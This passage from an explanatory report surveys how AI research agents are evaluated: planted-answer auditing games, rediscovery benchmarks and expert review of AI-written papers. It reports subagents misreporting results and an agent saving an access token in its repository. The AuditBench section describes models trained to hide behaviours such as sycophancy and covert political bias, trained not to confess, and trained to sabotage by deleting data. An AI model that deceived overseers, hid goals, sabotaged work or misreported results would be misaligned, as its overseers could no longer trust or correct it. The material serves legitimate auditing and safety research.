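These perfect scores are less impressive than they look, partly because the three groups of planted faults correspond to the three checks. Li and colleagues attribute the scores to the fixed logic of those checks. The planted effects were also large, at 2.5 times the baseline scale. On the original tasks, where some real effects are weaker, the system found 92.4% of true mechanisms and had a false revision rate of 4.8%.

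### Models with a hidden behaviour

In machine learning, the planted answer can be an odd behavior that researchers train into a model. An investigator who doesn't know what they changed then tries to identify the behavior. Researchers call this an auditing game and the altered model a "model organism", by analogy with laboratory animals.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) trains models to show one of 14 behaviours, such as agreeing with users who are wrong or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. It instils each behaviour with either example conversations or documents describing it, and uses one of two methods to train each model not to confess, which gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

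The investigator was an agent using Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It questioned each target and then listed ten guesses, and a model judge decided whether any of them matched. With chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Adding the best tool, which prompts the target to continue many different pieces of text, raised this to 58%.

Earlier games used human investigators. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, three of four teams found a hidden objective in a 2025 game, but people cannot play the same game again once they know the answer. Agents can be run on it repeatedly. An investigator agent in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agests* succeeded at that game 13% of the time, and 42% when many agents ran in parallel and pooled their findings.

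The AuditBench success rate doesn't show how often the agent would report a problem in a model that has none. All 56 models have something to find, and an agent succeeds even if it guesses wrong nine times before getting it right on the tenth. Anthropic ran a blind audit of five models that included two ordinary ones. It had trained the other three to commit sabotage, such as deleting data, and a human auditor working with an AI agent had to pick them out.

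### Flaws planted in research

Designers can also plant a mistake in a piece of research and ask an agent to find it. This tests criticism more than discovery, but an agent that can't find flaws in other experiments is unlikely to notice them in its own.

*Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) introduces 1,858 pairs of experiment plans. One plan in each pair describes a published experiment, and the other is a copy with a single flaw added, such as tuning one method more than its rival. The median edit changed only 2% of the text. A model is given both plans and must pick the sounder one. It gets credit only if it chooses correctly in both presentation orders, so random guessing would score 25%. Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 scored highest, at 78–79%, with Opus 5's answers used where Fable 5 declined to respond.

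As with control twins, a model earns nothing on these pairs by calling everything flawed. Claude Opus 4.6 was right about 66% of the time when each order of the two plans counted separately, but only 43% of the time when it had to be right in both orders. When one of the stronger models got only one order right, its explanation usually named the real flaw, so it had found the problem in one order and missed it in the other.

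A perfect judge might not score 100% here, because Ebadian and colleagues estimate from human checks that only 86% of the pairs are valid. They also removed pairs that a panel of models found easy, which lowers scores.

Finding a flaw in a whole paper is harder. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used language models to insert errors that undermine a paper's central claim, producing 713 paper-and-error pairs. GPT-5, the best of the five 2025 models tested, found the faulty passage 39.1% of the time with ten guesses and 19.2% with three. *FLAWS* used only peer-reviewed papers to limit errors already in the originals, since a model that reported one would get no credit for it.

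*DiscoveryAgent* (2026) avoids model judges by corrupting numbered claims in research reports and checking whether an AI auditor lists the numbers of the corrupted claims. The auditor does this both with and without the record of the research, which shows how much the record helps. Different systems' reports are hard to compare because the flaws planted in one may be easier to spot than those in another. In an accompanying study with human researchers, everyone received the same corrupted paper and code.

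*SoundnessBench* (2026) instead uses conference reviewers' scores to label 1,099 research proposals as stronger or weaker. None of the weaknesses are planted, but the labels are only as accurate as the reviewers' opinions.

### Objections and replies

With a planted answer, the designers have already decided what is interesting. The model in the document-length example might also have a natural tendency to miss facts in the middle, and an agent that found it would be right but score nothing. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge this problem, since they did not remove the quirks their base model already had. *TruthInsightBench* (2026) argues that a hidden target is better suited to testing reproduction and rediscovery than open-ended discovery, where an agent must decide for itself which phenomena are worth making claims about.

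This limits what the score means, but the score is still useful. A planted answer can't test taste, but it can test whether an agent's conclusions follow the evidence, and the control twin tests this even if the planted effect is dull. Designers can also audit the unaltered model first and give agents credit for reporting any quirks the audit found.

Agents may also look for signs of the planted answer instead of studying the problem. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), researchers trained models to believe false facts, and an investigator could uncover a fact by asking whether the model had any "surprising beliefs". This worked because of quirks in the training documents and would not help with an ordinary model.

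Expecting an effect can change an agent's answer. Liu gave agents the same data and told them, in one added sentence, either that earlier research pointed to a real signal or that a signal was very unlikely. Opus claimed success in 61% of samples after the first version and 32% after the second, and Terra did so in 87% and 34%. An agent that knows a test always contains something to find might also claim success more often.

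Control twins are a good defence. If half the tasks have no planted effect, an agent that always reports one gets at least half the tasks wrong. Designers can also try the obvious tricks before the test, as Lorup did with scripted shortcuts. *Believe It or Not* recommends checking for simple tricks and making sure the training documents don't describe the planted facts as surprising.

It is harder to show that success carries over to natural effects. Averaged across tools, AuditBench's investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest, although the types differed only in how the same behaviours were trained in. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) found a similar problem with tools that examine a model's internals. In most cases, their performance depended heavily on how the researchers had trained in the behaviour. Nobody knows which kind of training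 produces models most like those that have gone wrong by themselves.

Sheshadri and colleagues respond by testing on several kinds of model, so that a tool can't look good just because it suits one of them. *How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes checking that the altered model shows the behaviour reliably and remains about as capable as the original.

Failure on planted effects is more informative than success, because an agent that misses a large planted effect will probably miss a subtle natural one. For this reason, Anthropic's audit used saboteurs that made no attempt to hide, to see whether its methods work in basic cases. Rediscovery tests use natural effects instead, but the agent may have seen the published finding in its training data.

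## Can agents rediscover findings that are withheld from them?

A rediscovery test gives an agent the research question behind a published paper, withholds the paper, and scores the agent's conclusions against the published ones. Researchers and peer reviewers have already judged the finding worth publishing, which is not true of a planted effect.

### How FIRE-Bench turns a paper into a score

Wang and colleagues use five steps, which the position question can illustrate:

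1. **Map the paper.** GPT-5 Pro writes out the paper's structure as a tree of research problems. The root is the broadest question, in this case whether language models use information equally well wherever it appears in a long text. Each branch is a narrower question. Each leaf is one experiment, with its data, method and measure, tied to a figure or table.
2. **Pick the finding.** The researchers choose a leaf that corresponds to a main figure or table. Its result becomes the hidden answer.
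3. **Hand over the parent question.** The agent receives the question one level above that leaf, along with the leaf's data and measure. Handing over the leaf would turn the task into replication.
4. **Split the texts into claims.** GPT-5.2 breaks both the agent's conclusion and the paper's account of the result into atomic claims, each stating a single number, trend or comparison.
5. **Match the claims.** GPT-5.2 decides which of the agent's claims follow from the paper's claims, and which of the paper's claims the agent missed.

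The score combines two fractions:

- precision = matched claims / claims the agent made
- recall = matched claims / claims in the paper
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the paper's text yields four claims: accuracy is highest when the relevant document comes first, high when it comes last, and lowest when it is in the middle, and this pattern holds for 10, 20 and 30 documents. The agent reports five claims: the first position is best, the middle is worst, longer questions are harder, larger models do better, and the wording of the question matters more than position. The agent's first two claims match claims in the paper, so precision is 2/5 = 0.40, recall is 2/4 = 0.50, and F1 is 2 × 0.40 × 0.50 / 0.90 = 0.44.

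F1 discourages padding. An agent that made 20 claims, including all four true ones, would have a recall of 1 but a precision of 0.20, for an F1 of 0.33. Wang and colleagues multiply F1 by 100, so 0.44 becomes 44.

### What the 2025 agents recovered

Wang and colleagues ran four agents on 30 tasks, three times each, mostly in August 2025. The models are now more than a year old.

| Agent | Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
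|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4 | 52.1 | 48.3 | 46.7 |
| Codex | GPT-5 | 44.8 | 49.0 | 41.9 |
| OpenHands | GPT-5 | 41.7 | 41.4 | 37.9 |
| OpenHands | o4-mini | 36.8 | 36.6 | 31.9 |

The agents did best when the question pointed to an obvious experiment. Codex averaged 91.7 on the position question. On ten further tasks in computer vision and neural network analysis, three of the agents averaged between 13 and 30.

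Results also varied widely between runs of the same task. For Claude Code, the standard deviation across three runs was typically 37% of the average. On a task about whether models can tell a test from real use, Claude Code averaged 66.7 with a standard deviation of 47.1, which is what two perfect runs and one zero would produce.

Wang and colleagues had a language model read each run's log alongside the original paper and assign every wrong or missing claim to a stage of the work, then reviewed its choices. They attribute 73.6% of errors to planning, 17.8% to analysis and conclusions, 5.6% to running the experiments and 3.0% to writing the code. In a typical analysis error, an agent working on the position task concluded that accuracy falls as the relevant document moves back and missed the slight recovery at the end.

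The planning figure partly reflects how Wang and colleagues defined the categories. Planning errors include any "method deviation", which means using a different method from the human researchers. They also instructed the model to look for planning errors before analysis errors. Some of the 73.6% may therefore be reasonable designs that led to a different answer.

The main example of bad planning is a task about racial bias in medical predictions. The human researchers removed every racial indicator from patients' notes, put back one race label at a time, and compared the costs and hospital stays that GPT-3.5 predicted. Without the first step, hints left in the notes can obscure the label's effect. According to Wang and colleagues, every agent skipped this removal step. Two of the four agents scored 0, and the others averaged 10.5 and 34.2.

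However, a report in the paper's appendix describes an agent that did remove the racial cues. For each of 100 patients, it wrote five prompts that were identical except for race, and it found no reliable difference between races. Its evidence was weak because it could read only 182 of the 500 answers, not because it lacked a control. The answer key may also be faulty. In the appendix's example of an error on this task, the reference claim is about recommendations for expensive procedures and perceptions of patients, while the question is about costs and hospital stays.

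### Newer scores

In March 2026, the official leaderboard still listed only the four original agents. Yu, Bai and colleagues (2026) report newer scores for GPT-5 on 12 FIRE-Bench tasks. A single run averaged 31.5. A simple loop that kept any change that improved the score reached 70.2, with an average of 27 attempts per task. PrimeScientist, their system for choosing which research plans to try again, reached 77.4 with about 13 attempts.

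These results are not comparable with the 46.7 above. The systems received their F1 score after every attempt and could revise their conclusions until it rose, which turns a question with a hidden answer into a fixed-metric task. Yu and colleagues also report the best attempt on each task, which will usually score well above the average attempt.

Even the single runs are hard to compare. Yu and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both ran GPT-5 through Codex, but on the same 12 tasks, Yu and colleagues' scores average 31.5 and Wang and colleagues' average 53.8. Luck alone would rarely produce a gap that large, so the set-ups probably differed in some way that matters, such as the version of Codex or the time allowed.

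The closest evidence on current models comes from *EurekaBench* (Geng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which has 26 problems across six sciences, only three of them in computer science. It gave each agent a puzzling observation, a simulator or model to experiment on, and four hours to propose a mechanism. Agents could search the web but could not open the source papers. Experts wrote 306 yes-or-no questions about what a good mechanism should explain, and two AI models judged the answers.

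Claude Fable 5.1 did best among the agents, with mechanisms that supported 42.4% of the expected insights, compared with 29.4% for GPT-6 Astra. The mechanisms that human scientists had already found supported 69.7%. Both agents nearly matched the human mechanisms at predicting new measurements, at 47.4% against 48.8%, so they could fit the data without explaining much. The comparison favours the humans, because some of the questions come from their own studies and they had far more than four hours, but it still suggests that current agents have not closed the gap with human scientists.

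### Station

*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) tests a larger system called Station. Six agents, built on models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, share a workspace for 300 rounds. Each agent chooses its own direction, runs experiments, and can publish papers for the others to read. Another agent then combines the findings into a report of about 8,000 words.

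Agents without a metric tend to drop hard questions for easier ones, a habit known as the streetlight effect. Du and Chung added two mechanisms to counter it:

- **The Supervisor** is an agent that approves the others' research proposals and holds them to the chosen direction for at least 60 rounds. It cannot run experiments or suggest topics.
- **Meta Reflection** makes each agent stop every 50 rounds and review its own work as an outside human expert would. For example, the agent may have to ask whether it gave up on an idea after too few experiments. GPT-5.5 writes all these reviews, whichever model the agent normally uses.

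The three test questions come from papers that ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, selected for oral presentation in 2025 and 2026. The first is whether a game-playing program forms internal plans without being trained to plan. The second is whether a language model's outputs have low-rank structure, meaning that a few underlying patterns can reproduce most of them. The third is how recurrent neural networks, which process inputs one at a time, store information about earlier inputs.

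Du and Chung split each paper's main findings into 10 to 12 sub-discoveries before running anything. They disabled web access but supplied the materials needed for the experiments, such as the trained game-playing program. GPT-5.5 counted a sub-discovery as recovered if the final report stated it and gave evidence for it.

Du and Chung compared Station with two other systems, giving each at least as much experiment time as Station. Codex Multiagent-v2 has a lead agent that delegates work to others. AI Scientist-v2 searches through a tree of possible experiments, and they ran it separately with each of three models. The table shows the share of sub-discoveries recovered, averaged over three runs.

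| Question | Sub-discoveries | Station | Codex Multiagent-v2 | AI Scientist-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans in a game-playing program | 11 | 75.8% | 6.1% | 6.1–19.2% |
| Low-rank structure in outputs | 12 | 70.4% | 33.3% | 32.4–37.0% |
| Memory in recurrent networks | 10 | 41.9% | 6.7% | 0.0–11.1% |
| Average | | 62.7% | 15.4% | 14.4–20.6% |

These percentages measure recall, while FIRE-Bench scores measure F1. A report that made 20 claims, including all four correct ones, would score 100% on recall and 33 on F1. Station's 62.7% and Claude Code's 46.7 therefore do not show which system is better at research.

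### What the two mechanisms added

Removing both the Supervisor and Meta Reflection lowered Station's recovery on the planning question from 75.8% to 57.9%. Recovery fell most for experiments that alter the program's internal plans to see whether its behaviour changes. These experiments build on earlier results. Agents also stayed with a project for 55.5 rounds on average, down from 67.0.

Du and Chung removed the mechanisms together, on one question with three runs, so the test cannot separate their effects. Without them, Station still scored 57.9%, three times the best rival score on that question, so it kept most of its lead. Du and Chung do not credit the remaining lead to letting agents choose their own directions, because Station also mixed models from several companies, while each rival run used a single model family.

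Station recovered 61.2% of the sub-discoveries in the first 100 rounds, and the remaining 200 rounds added only 1.5 percentage points.

### What stayed unrecovered

Station usually recovered the initial findings but missed those the human researchers built on them. On the planning question, it recovered nearly all the findings about where the program represents its future moves, but not the finding that the program plans both forward from the boxes it has to push and backward from their targets.

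On the low-rank question, Station recovered every finding about the structure itself, but only 18.5% of those about using the structure to predict what a model will output. On the memory question, it recovered 7.4% of the findings about how some networks abruptly discard old information. Agents often worked on improving memory performance instead, where they could track their progress with a score.

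### Two questions without a source paper

Du and Chung also ran Station once on each of two questions for which they had no paper to check the answers against. They picked out the promising findings by hand and tested them further.

One question was about subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from seemingly unrelated training data. For example, a model trained on number sequences written by a cat-loving model may start to prefer cats. Station's agents used LoRA, the small add-on matrices described earlier, and found that the trait transferred best when the matrices were of medium size. Human researchers reported the same pattern at about the same time, after the agents' training cutoff. A later study found that the pattern disappears with enough training data and a learning rate tuned for each matrix size, so agreement with a human paper is weak evidence that a finding holds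 generally.

The agents went further and restored the transfer by training large add-on matrices only in the model's early layers. Du and Chung believe this is new. In their follow-up tests, cat preference rose to 30.2%, versus 4.4% when they adapted all the layers and 5.7% in the unmodified model. The method also worked for four other animals.

The other question was why models that read images sometimes describe things that are not there. The agents found that halving certain signals in the last two layers raised the number of correct answers from 28 to 35 out of 40. Another group proposed a similar method at about the same time. But when Du and Chung tried the change on 1,000 new examples, the same model's accuracy rose only from 88.4% to 89.2%. Three other models gained between 1.2 and 12.7 points. The effect seems real, but it was much smaller on the original model than the first 40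 examples suggested.

### Valid findings that do not match

An agent that finds something correct but different loses credit, as with a planted answer. To check how often this happens, Wang and colleagues sorted the agents' unmatched claims into four types. Of these, 4.5% to 10.9%, depending on the agent, were "alternative" claims, which are plausible but go beyond the paper's results. Between 76.4% and 95.0% either contradicted the paper or did not address the question.

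That check cannot show that the contradictory claims were wrong, because it also uses the paper as its standard. In the self-correction task, for example, the published finding is that language models cannot reliably improve their reasoning by reviewing their own answers. One agent found that GPT-4o's score on school maths problems rose from 63% to 97% after two rounds of review. GPT-4o may be better at correcting itself than the older models in the paper. But the weaker GPT-3.5 started at 83% in the same test, which suggests that something went wrong with GPT-4o's first answers. Someone would have to examine the experiment to tell which explanation is right, and claim matching does not include that step.

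Station's score neither rewards nor penalises findings outside the checklist. To see whether agents were also asking good questions there, Du and Chung had an author of the planning paper rate 24 research proposals that did not overlap with the paper's findings. The author rated 75% of them 1 or 2 out of 5 and said that they focused too much on minor details. This is one person's opinion, but it suggests that the checklist left out few valuable ideas.

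### Memory of the paper

Wang and colleagues checked whether agents were remembering the papers by comparing scores on tasks published before and after each model's training data ended, at each of three difficulty levels. If memory helped much, agents should score higher on the older tasks.

Wang and colleagues found no consistent advantage on older tasks over newer ones. OpenHands with GPT-5 scored 44.5 on older medium-difficulty tasks and 23.1 on newer ones, but 22.6 on older hard tasks and 31.0 on newer ones. Each group contains only one to eight tasks, so the comparison could detect a large effect but easily miss a moderate one. They acknowledge that it does not rule out contamination.

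They also argue that an agent that remembers a paper still has to write code, run it and draw conclusions from the output. That makes copying harder, but the score depends only on the conclusions, so an agent could remember the answer, run a poor experiment and still get credit. Agents in FIRE-Bench also had web access, although the researchers found no sign in the logs that any looked up the papers.

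The planning paper came out in April 2025, and the training data for Station's models ends between January 2025 and January 2026, so some of the models may have seen the paper. Du and Chung reply that the rival systems, which used models from the same set, recovered few of the findings. Asking the models directly also failed to recover most of them. Simple recall is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result. A vague memory could still help an agent choose which experiment to run, and Station was better than its rivals at following up its results.

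### Hints in the question

Even an agent that has never seen the paper learns something about the finding from the research question, because researchers usually phrase the question after they know the answer. One question in FIRE-Bench is whether more AI-written persona content "systematically worsen[s]" simulations of a population. It does, and Codex averaged 88.6 on that task. Another is how a model's false statements "snowball". An agent given only the topic would first have to suspect that these effects exist.

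Station's low-rank question includes the term "low-rank structure", and every system recovered at least 86% of the findings about that structure. The question also mentions prediction and generation, but Station recovered few of the findings about them and the other systems almost none. A hint in the question can help an agent choose what to study, but the agent may still be unable to do the experiment.

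The people who prepare the task can also introduce knowledge of the answer. Chung is an author of both the planning paper and Station. He and Du fixed the checklist before the runs and published it so others can judge whether it is fair. This guards against adjusting the checklist to suit the results, but not against choosing materials that lead towards the known answer.

An agent can earn points from memory, hints or general knowledge. One way to measure this is to have a model answer the question without running any experiments, then score its guess in the usual way. An agent's research should be judged by how far it improves on that score.

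### The model that does the matching

Both environments rely on an AI model to decide whether two findings are the same. Wang and colleagues report an F1 of 0.89 for the automatic system against a human annotator, but according to their appendix, this check tested how well the system split reports into claims, not how well it matched those claims to the paper.

The comparison could also be loose. In one of their examples, a human found three claims in an agent's report on the position question, including that accuracy recovers slightly at the last position. The automatic system missed that claim and instead listed the advice to put important content first. Wang and colleagues counted the two as equivalent and gave the system a perfect score. The recovery is part of the published finding, so an agent that reported it correctly could lose credit if the system missed it.

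Station's check is more direct. An author of the planning paper judged six reports without knowing which system had written them, and agreed with the automatic grader on 64 of 66 decisions about whether a report had recovered a sub-discovery. But four of the six reports came from the rival systems, which recovered very little, so many of those decisions were probably easy rejections. The check also covered only the planning question. The findings about low-rank structure and memory are more abstract, so it may be harder to decide whether a differently worded claim states the same finding.

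## What can expert reviewers establish?

Expert reviewers can recognize a good finding that the designers of an answer key did not foresee, because they judge the work itself. In *Closing the Empirical Loop*, AI agents ran three cognitive science studies with human participants, and the research team had experts review the manuscripts because no objective test of a manuscript's quality exists yet. Machine learning conferences already use expert review, and two companies have put AI-written papers through it.

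### Two AI-written papers in peer review

Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, built The AI Scientist, a system that proposes an idea, runs the experiments and writes the paper. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes submitting three of the system's papers to an ICLR 2025 workshop on the limitations of deep learning, including promising ideas that had not worked. The organisers had agreed to the experiment. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions were AI-written, but not which ones.

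One of the three papers, which reported a negative result, received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the workshop's average acceptance threshold. The organisers said they would in all likelihood have accepted it, but Yamada and colleagues withdrew it because they had decided in advance to withdraw any AI-written paper. The other two papers did not meet the threshold.

*The AI Scientist-v2* (2025) describes its three manuscripts as fully autonomous, and nobody edited the ideas, code or text. But people did choose which outputs to carry forward at each stage, looking for ideas that fitted the workshop, code that ran and implemented the idea, and correct formatting. Yamada and colleagues point out that without this filtering the system would have produced the same papers, along with others, at a higher total cost. That is true, but the success rate of one in three applies only to hand-picked papers,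 and the rate for everything the system wrote was probably lower.

The workshop was also less selective than the main ICLR conference, accepting 70% of submissions compared with 32%. At that rate, about two of three average submissions would have been accepted. The team's own researchers reviewed the papers and concluded that one was good enough for a workshop and none for the main conference.

Intology, another AI company, met a higher standard in the same year. Its system, Zochi, produced a paper on getting language models to answer requests they should refuse, and ACL 2025, a leading conference on language processing, accepted it for the main proceedings. Kirgis and colleagues note that people helped prepare the manuscript, reviewed it internally and took part in the rebuttal, where authors answer reviewers' criticisms. A good rebuttal can change a reviewer's mind, so the acceptance partly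 reflects human work.

### How much an acceptance proves

In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, tested its reviewing by giving the same papers to two separate committees. The 2021 test covered 10% of submissions, and the committees made different decisions on 23% of them, according to *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026). Drawing on both experiments, Kirgis and colleagues report that about half the variation in review scores was subjective and that a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

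Those two figures are consistent because the committees reject most submissions. Suppose two committees each accept 24 of the same 100 papers and disagree on 24. Each committee then accepted 12 papers that the other rejected, which leaves 12 that both accepted. Committees that picked 24 papers at random would disagree on about 36.

Because of this noise, submitting more often improves the odds of an acceptance. If each of a system's papers has a 10% chance of acceptance, 20 submissions will produce at least one acceptance 88% of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰ = 0.88). Generating papers is cheap, and Kirgis and colleagues warn that a developer can announce the acceptances without mentioning the failures. Yamada and colleagues did report their two failures and submitted to no other venue.

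Reviewers may also lack the knowledge or time to catch mistakes. As submissions have grown, conferences have sent more papers to people who are inexperienced or work in other areas. NeurIPS asks reviewers to examine a paper's core arguments but not to verify every line.

AI writes some peer reviews. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026) cites an estimate by Pangram Labs, which makes software for detecting AI-written text, that AI wrote about 21% of the official ICLR 2026 reviews in full. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) reports that, of 14,174 submissions to that conference, 8,108 had at least one AI review and 93 had no human review. For submissions with both kinds, human scores predicted the final decisions better than AI scores did (0.82 versus 0.71, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), although the people making the decisions may have discounted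 reviews that looked AI-written.

Even a careful reviewer usually sees only the paper. *The more you automate, the less you see* argues that reviewing the paper alone is inadequate for AI-generated research, because many methodological failures are not visible in the final text.

### Authors as graders

Kirgis and colleagues designed shadow evaluations to get reviewers who had spent months on the exact question. They used two manuscripts submitted to NeurIPS 2026 that were not yet public.

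The first manuscript was about personas, language models' stable patterns of behaviour. The agent had to find out whether researchers can measure and control personas as positions in a "trait space" by changing a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Existing methods use prompts, adjust the signals inside a running model, or require expensive retraining.

The second was about TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data, such as clinical records. It takes labelled examples as input alongside the new cases, and its accuracy can drop without warning when the new cases differ from the examples. The agent had to design an alarm that detects harmful changes and ignores harmless ones, without knowing the right answers for the new cases. It also had to explain why its method depends on how this kind of model works.

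The agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a scaffold that works with models from different companies. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, rented GPUs and full web access. It could pass work to subagents, separate AI workers with their own instructions. One subagent acted as a referee and was given only the finished paper and a NeurIPS review form. The agent was also told to send drafts to three outside AI reviewing tools.

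People intervened three times. They fixed a bug in OpenClaw, extended the deadline from five days to six, and asked the agents to rewrite papers that were almost impossible to follow. Before the extension, the agents had rated their own drafts a "weak reject", and Kirgis and colleagues wanted to see the best the agents could do.

The authors of the original manuscripts then reviewed the agents' papers as if for a leading conference.

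| Criterion | Personas paper | TabPFN paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (1–4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (1–4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (1–4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (1–4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (1–6) | 2 (reject) | 1 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence (1–5) | 4 | 5 |

David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute reviewed the personas paper. He objected that the agent had picked its five traits, such as "formal" and "cheerful", by hand. He also thought its main measure might be circular, because the agent trained models on text typical of a trait and then counted words typical of that trait. He did consider one result significant. Earlier research had found that training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it misbehave much more widely, but the agent's models picked up the style of such answers without the misbehaviour.

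Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto reviewed the TabPFN paper. The agent had tested a few signals inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could, which Nguyen called "proof by example". He added that those signals do fail in his experience, so the agent's negative results were right even though its general conclusion did not follow. He also recognised the alarm that the agent recommended as a published method, or part of one, an overlap that a reviewer from outside this small area might well have missed. The alarm scored 0.76 on artificial changes to the data, beating two existing methods, but 0.60 on real changes, on the same scale from 0.5 to 1.

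### Where the agents went wrong

Kirgis and colleagues also read the agents' logs, which took the team over a hundred hours according to *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay by two of the study's leaders. They identify five kinds of failure:

1. The agents misjudged what a publishable result requires. They dropped promising hypotheses after small tests and presented the weak negative results as findings.
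2. They answered criticism without new ideas. The AI referee never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, and the agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats.
3. They did not start again when an approach failed. The TabPFN agent discarded six approaches in the first 14 hours. With more than 100 hours left, it turned to arguing that no such detector could exist.
4. They managed their time and money badly. The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. One agent declared its work complete seven hours before the deadline, just after another rejection and with most of its model budget unspent.
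5. They lost track of instructions. Both papers ran past the nine-page limit, which would have led NeurIPS to reject them without review. One agent never used the paid review that came with its task.

The study's coauthors disagree about whether the underlying cause is a lack of creativity or the agents becoming locked into an early belief. The task may also have contributed to the third failure, because the agents had to deliver a paper and could not report that they had nothing worth publishing.

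The agents' problems lay outside engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, worked out why four rented GPU machines kept crashing, and produced complete papers. The only technical obstacle they needed a person to fix was the OpenClaw bug. Both reviewers were impressed by the literature reviews and said that the agents' first hypotheses resembled the reviewers' own early ideas.

The team found no significant reward hacking, which here would have meant misleading the grader with an attractive but unsupported result. The agents started with more marketable claims and dropped them when the evidence did not support them. Subagents misreported results five times, and the main agent caught every error. However, one agent saved an access token, a kind of password, in its code repository. Some collaborators also felt that settling so early on a negative result came close to reward hacking.

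### The forecasts and the rerun

Before the runs, Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve collaborators what they expected. The median forecast was a 30% chance that the authors would rate a paper a weak accept or better, though one person put it at 95%. Ten of the twelve correctly expected the agents to take shortcuts that a skilled researcher would avoid.

The forecasters were too pessimistic about engineering. Nine of the eleven who answered the question expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors it could not resolve, but none did. Seven expected selective reporting. The log review found no hidden or misrepresented experiments, although Africa thought the personas results came from choices made after the fact.

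The team then gave the TabPFN question to GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's scaffold. This agent spent most of its budget trying out hypotheses and had only a few hundred dollars left for writing. Its experiments were again too small, and the paper had misformatted figures and no new contribution. However, the agent found and used a dataset with a real shift, which the Opus agents had mostly avoided. It also recorded its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative result honestly. The two published expert reviews cover only the Opus papers, so Kirgis and colleagues assessed this run themselves.

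### How far to trust the verdicts

Kirgis and colleagues did two pilots, the two main runs and the rerun. The same failures appeared in all five runs, which makes bad luck an unlikely explanation, but every run used the same two questions, and that is a small sample.

The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. This may have influenced Africa, who wrote that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper", in a side comment he would have left out of a real review. The reviewers are also coauthors of the study, and a member of its core team is an author of the TabPFN manuscript.

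Kirgis and colleagues reply that the papers were unambiguously poor, and they have released the reviews and most of the other materials so that outside experts can check. Their best evidence is the review by the AI referee, which had never seen the original manuscripts and had no approach of its own to defend. That review contained many of the same objections, including the hand-picked traits and the conclusion drawn from a handful of signals. Favouritism is therefore unlikely to explain the rejections, though it could matter a great deal for a borderline paper. Setting the standard in advance, as Lee and colleagues did with their success conditions, would help.

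The reviewers in the study also graded only AI-written papers, so we don't know how they would have scored a competent human attempt at the same question that took a different approach from their own.

A better scaffold might have changed the outcome, and only one of the twelve forecasters ruled that out. The OpenClaw bug forced 14 restarts in the TabPFN run and five in the personas run, and the agent lost some of its working memory each time. Kirgis and colleagues argue that the restarts made little difference because the two runs had similar failures and produced papers of similar quality. That comparison is weak, because the runs tackled different questions and the one with more restarts got the lower score. The Codex rerun is better evidence because it reproduced most of the failures without OpenClaw, although the team spent less time tuning the Codex scaffold. The team had asked Claude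 Fable 5 to improve the OpenClaw scaffold after the pilots, and it made broad changes based on a single run.

Kirgis and colleagues also doubt that allowing more than six days would have changed the verdicts, because the reviewers criticised the choice of experiments and data more than their quantity.

The study's models are the part most likely to be out of date. The team could not test Anthropic's strongest model, Fable 5, because the company had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. In August 2026 the team planned further runs on more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5, but no results seem to have appeared by early December. They also want "adversarial collaborators", people who expect a different result, on the core team.

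### Comparing outputs with a published paper

A less demanding design uses papers that are already public. In *Real Science Is Harder Than Benchmarks* (2026), Ahmed, Amale and colleagues had AI research systems write full papers on questions from published studies. The topics included machine learning for drug discovery and economic modelling. Domain experts who had not written the original studies compared each AI-written paper with the original.

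Gulluoglu, Baby and colleagues (2026) report in *Practical Use of Advanced AI Frameworks on Real-Life Scientific Problems*, a companion study from the same group, that none of the five systems matched the scope or depth of the original studies. The same system also gave different results from run to run. The experts found severe hallucinations (invented content), large gaps in the systems' coverage of the literature, and overconfident conclusions.

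Gulluoglu and colleagues' own work shows what an expert can catch. They asked Kosmos, an autonomous research system, to predict which patients with certain immune diseases will not respond to treatment. After about eight hours, it delivered a polished report that claimed several major discoveries. The researchers noticed that Kosmos had missed two important datasets. It had also treated two others as independent when testing its models, although they came from the same research group and were nearly identical. Testing a model on almost the same data it learned from makes it look better than it is. A reader who did not know the datasets would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

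| Design | What the expert knows | Blind? | Cost | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind peer review | The general field, and sometimes the topic | Yes | Little for the developer; a few hours from each volunteer reviewer | Thousands of papers per conference |
| Shadow evaluation, by Kirgis and colleagues | The exact question, after months of work on it | No | Up to $3,000 of model use per run, plus GPUs and days of expert time | Two questions so far |
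| Comparison with a published paper, by Ahmed and colleagues | The field, with the original paper to hand | Hard to blind, because the original is known | Expert time for each comparison | Any published study an expert can assess, but the agent may have seen it |

Authors will always recognise their own paper, so a blind review would need a second group of specialists. They would receive the agent's paper and the human manuscript on the same question, without labels, before either became public. This would show whether reviewers with no stake in the answer agree with the authors' low scores, but it would require still more of the few experts who know each question well.

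## Can AI models judge research in place of experts?

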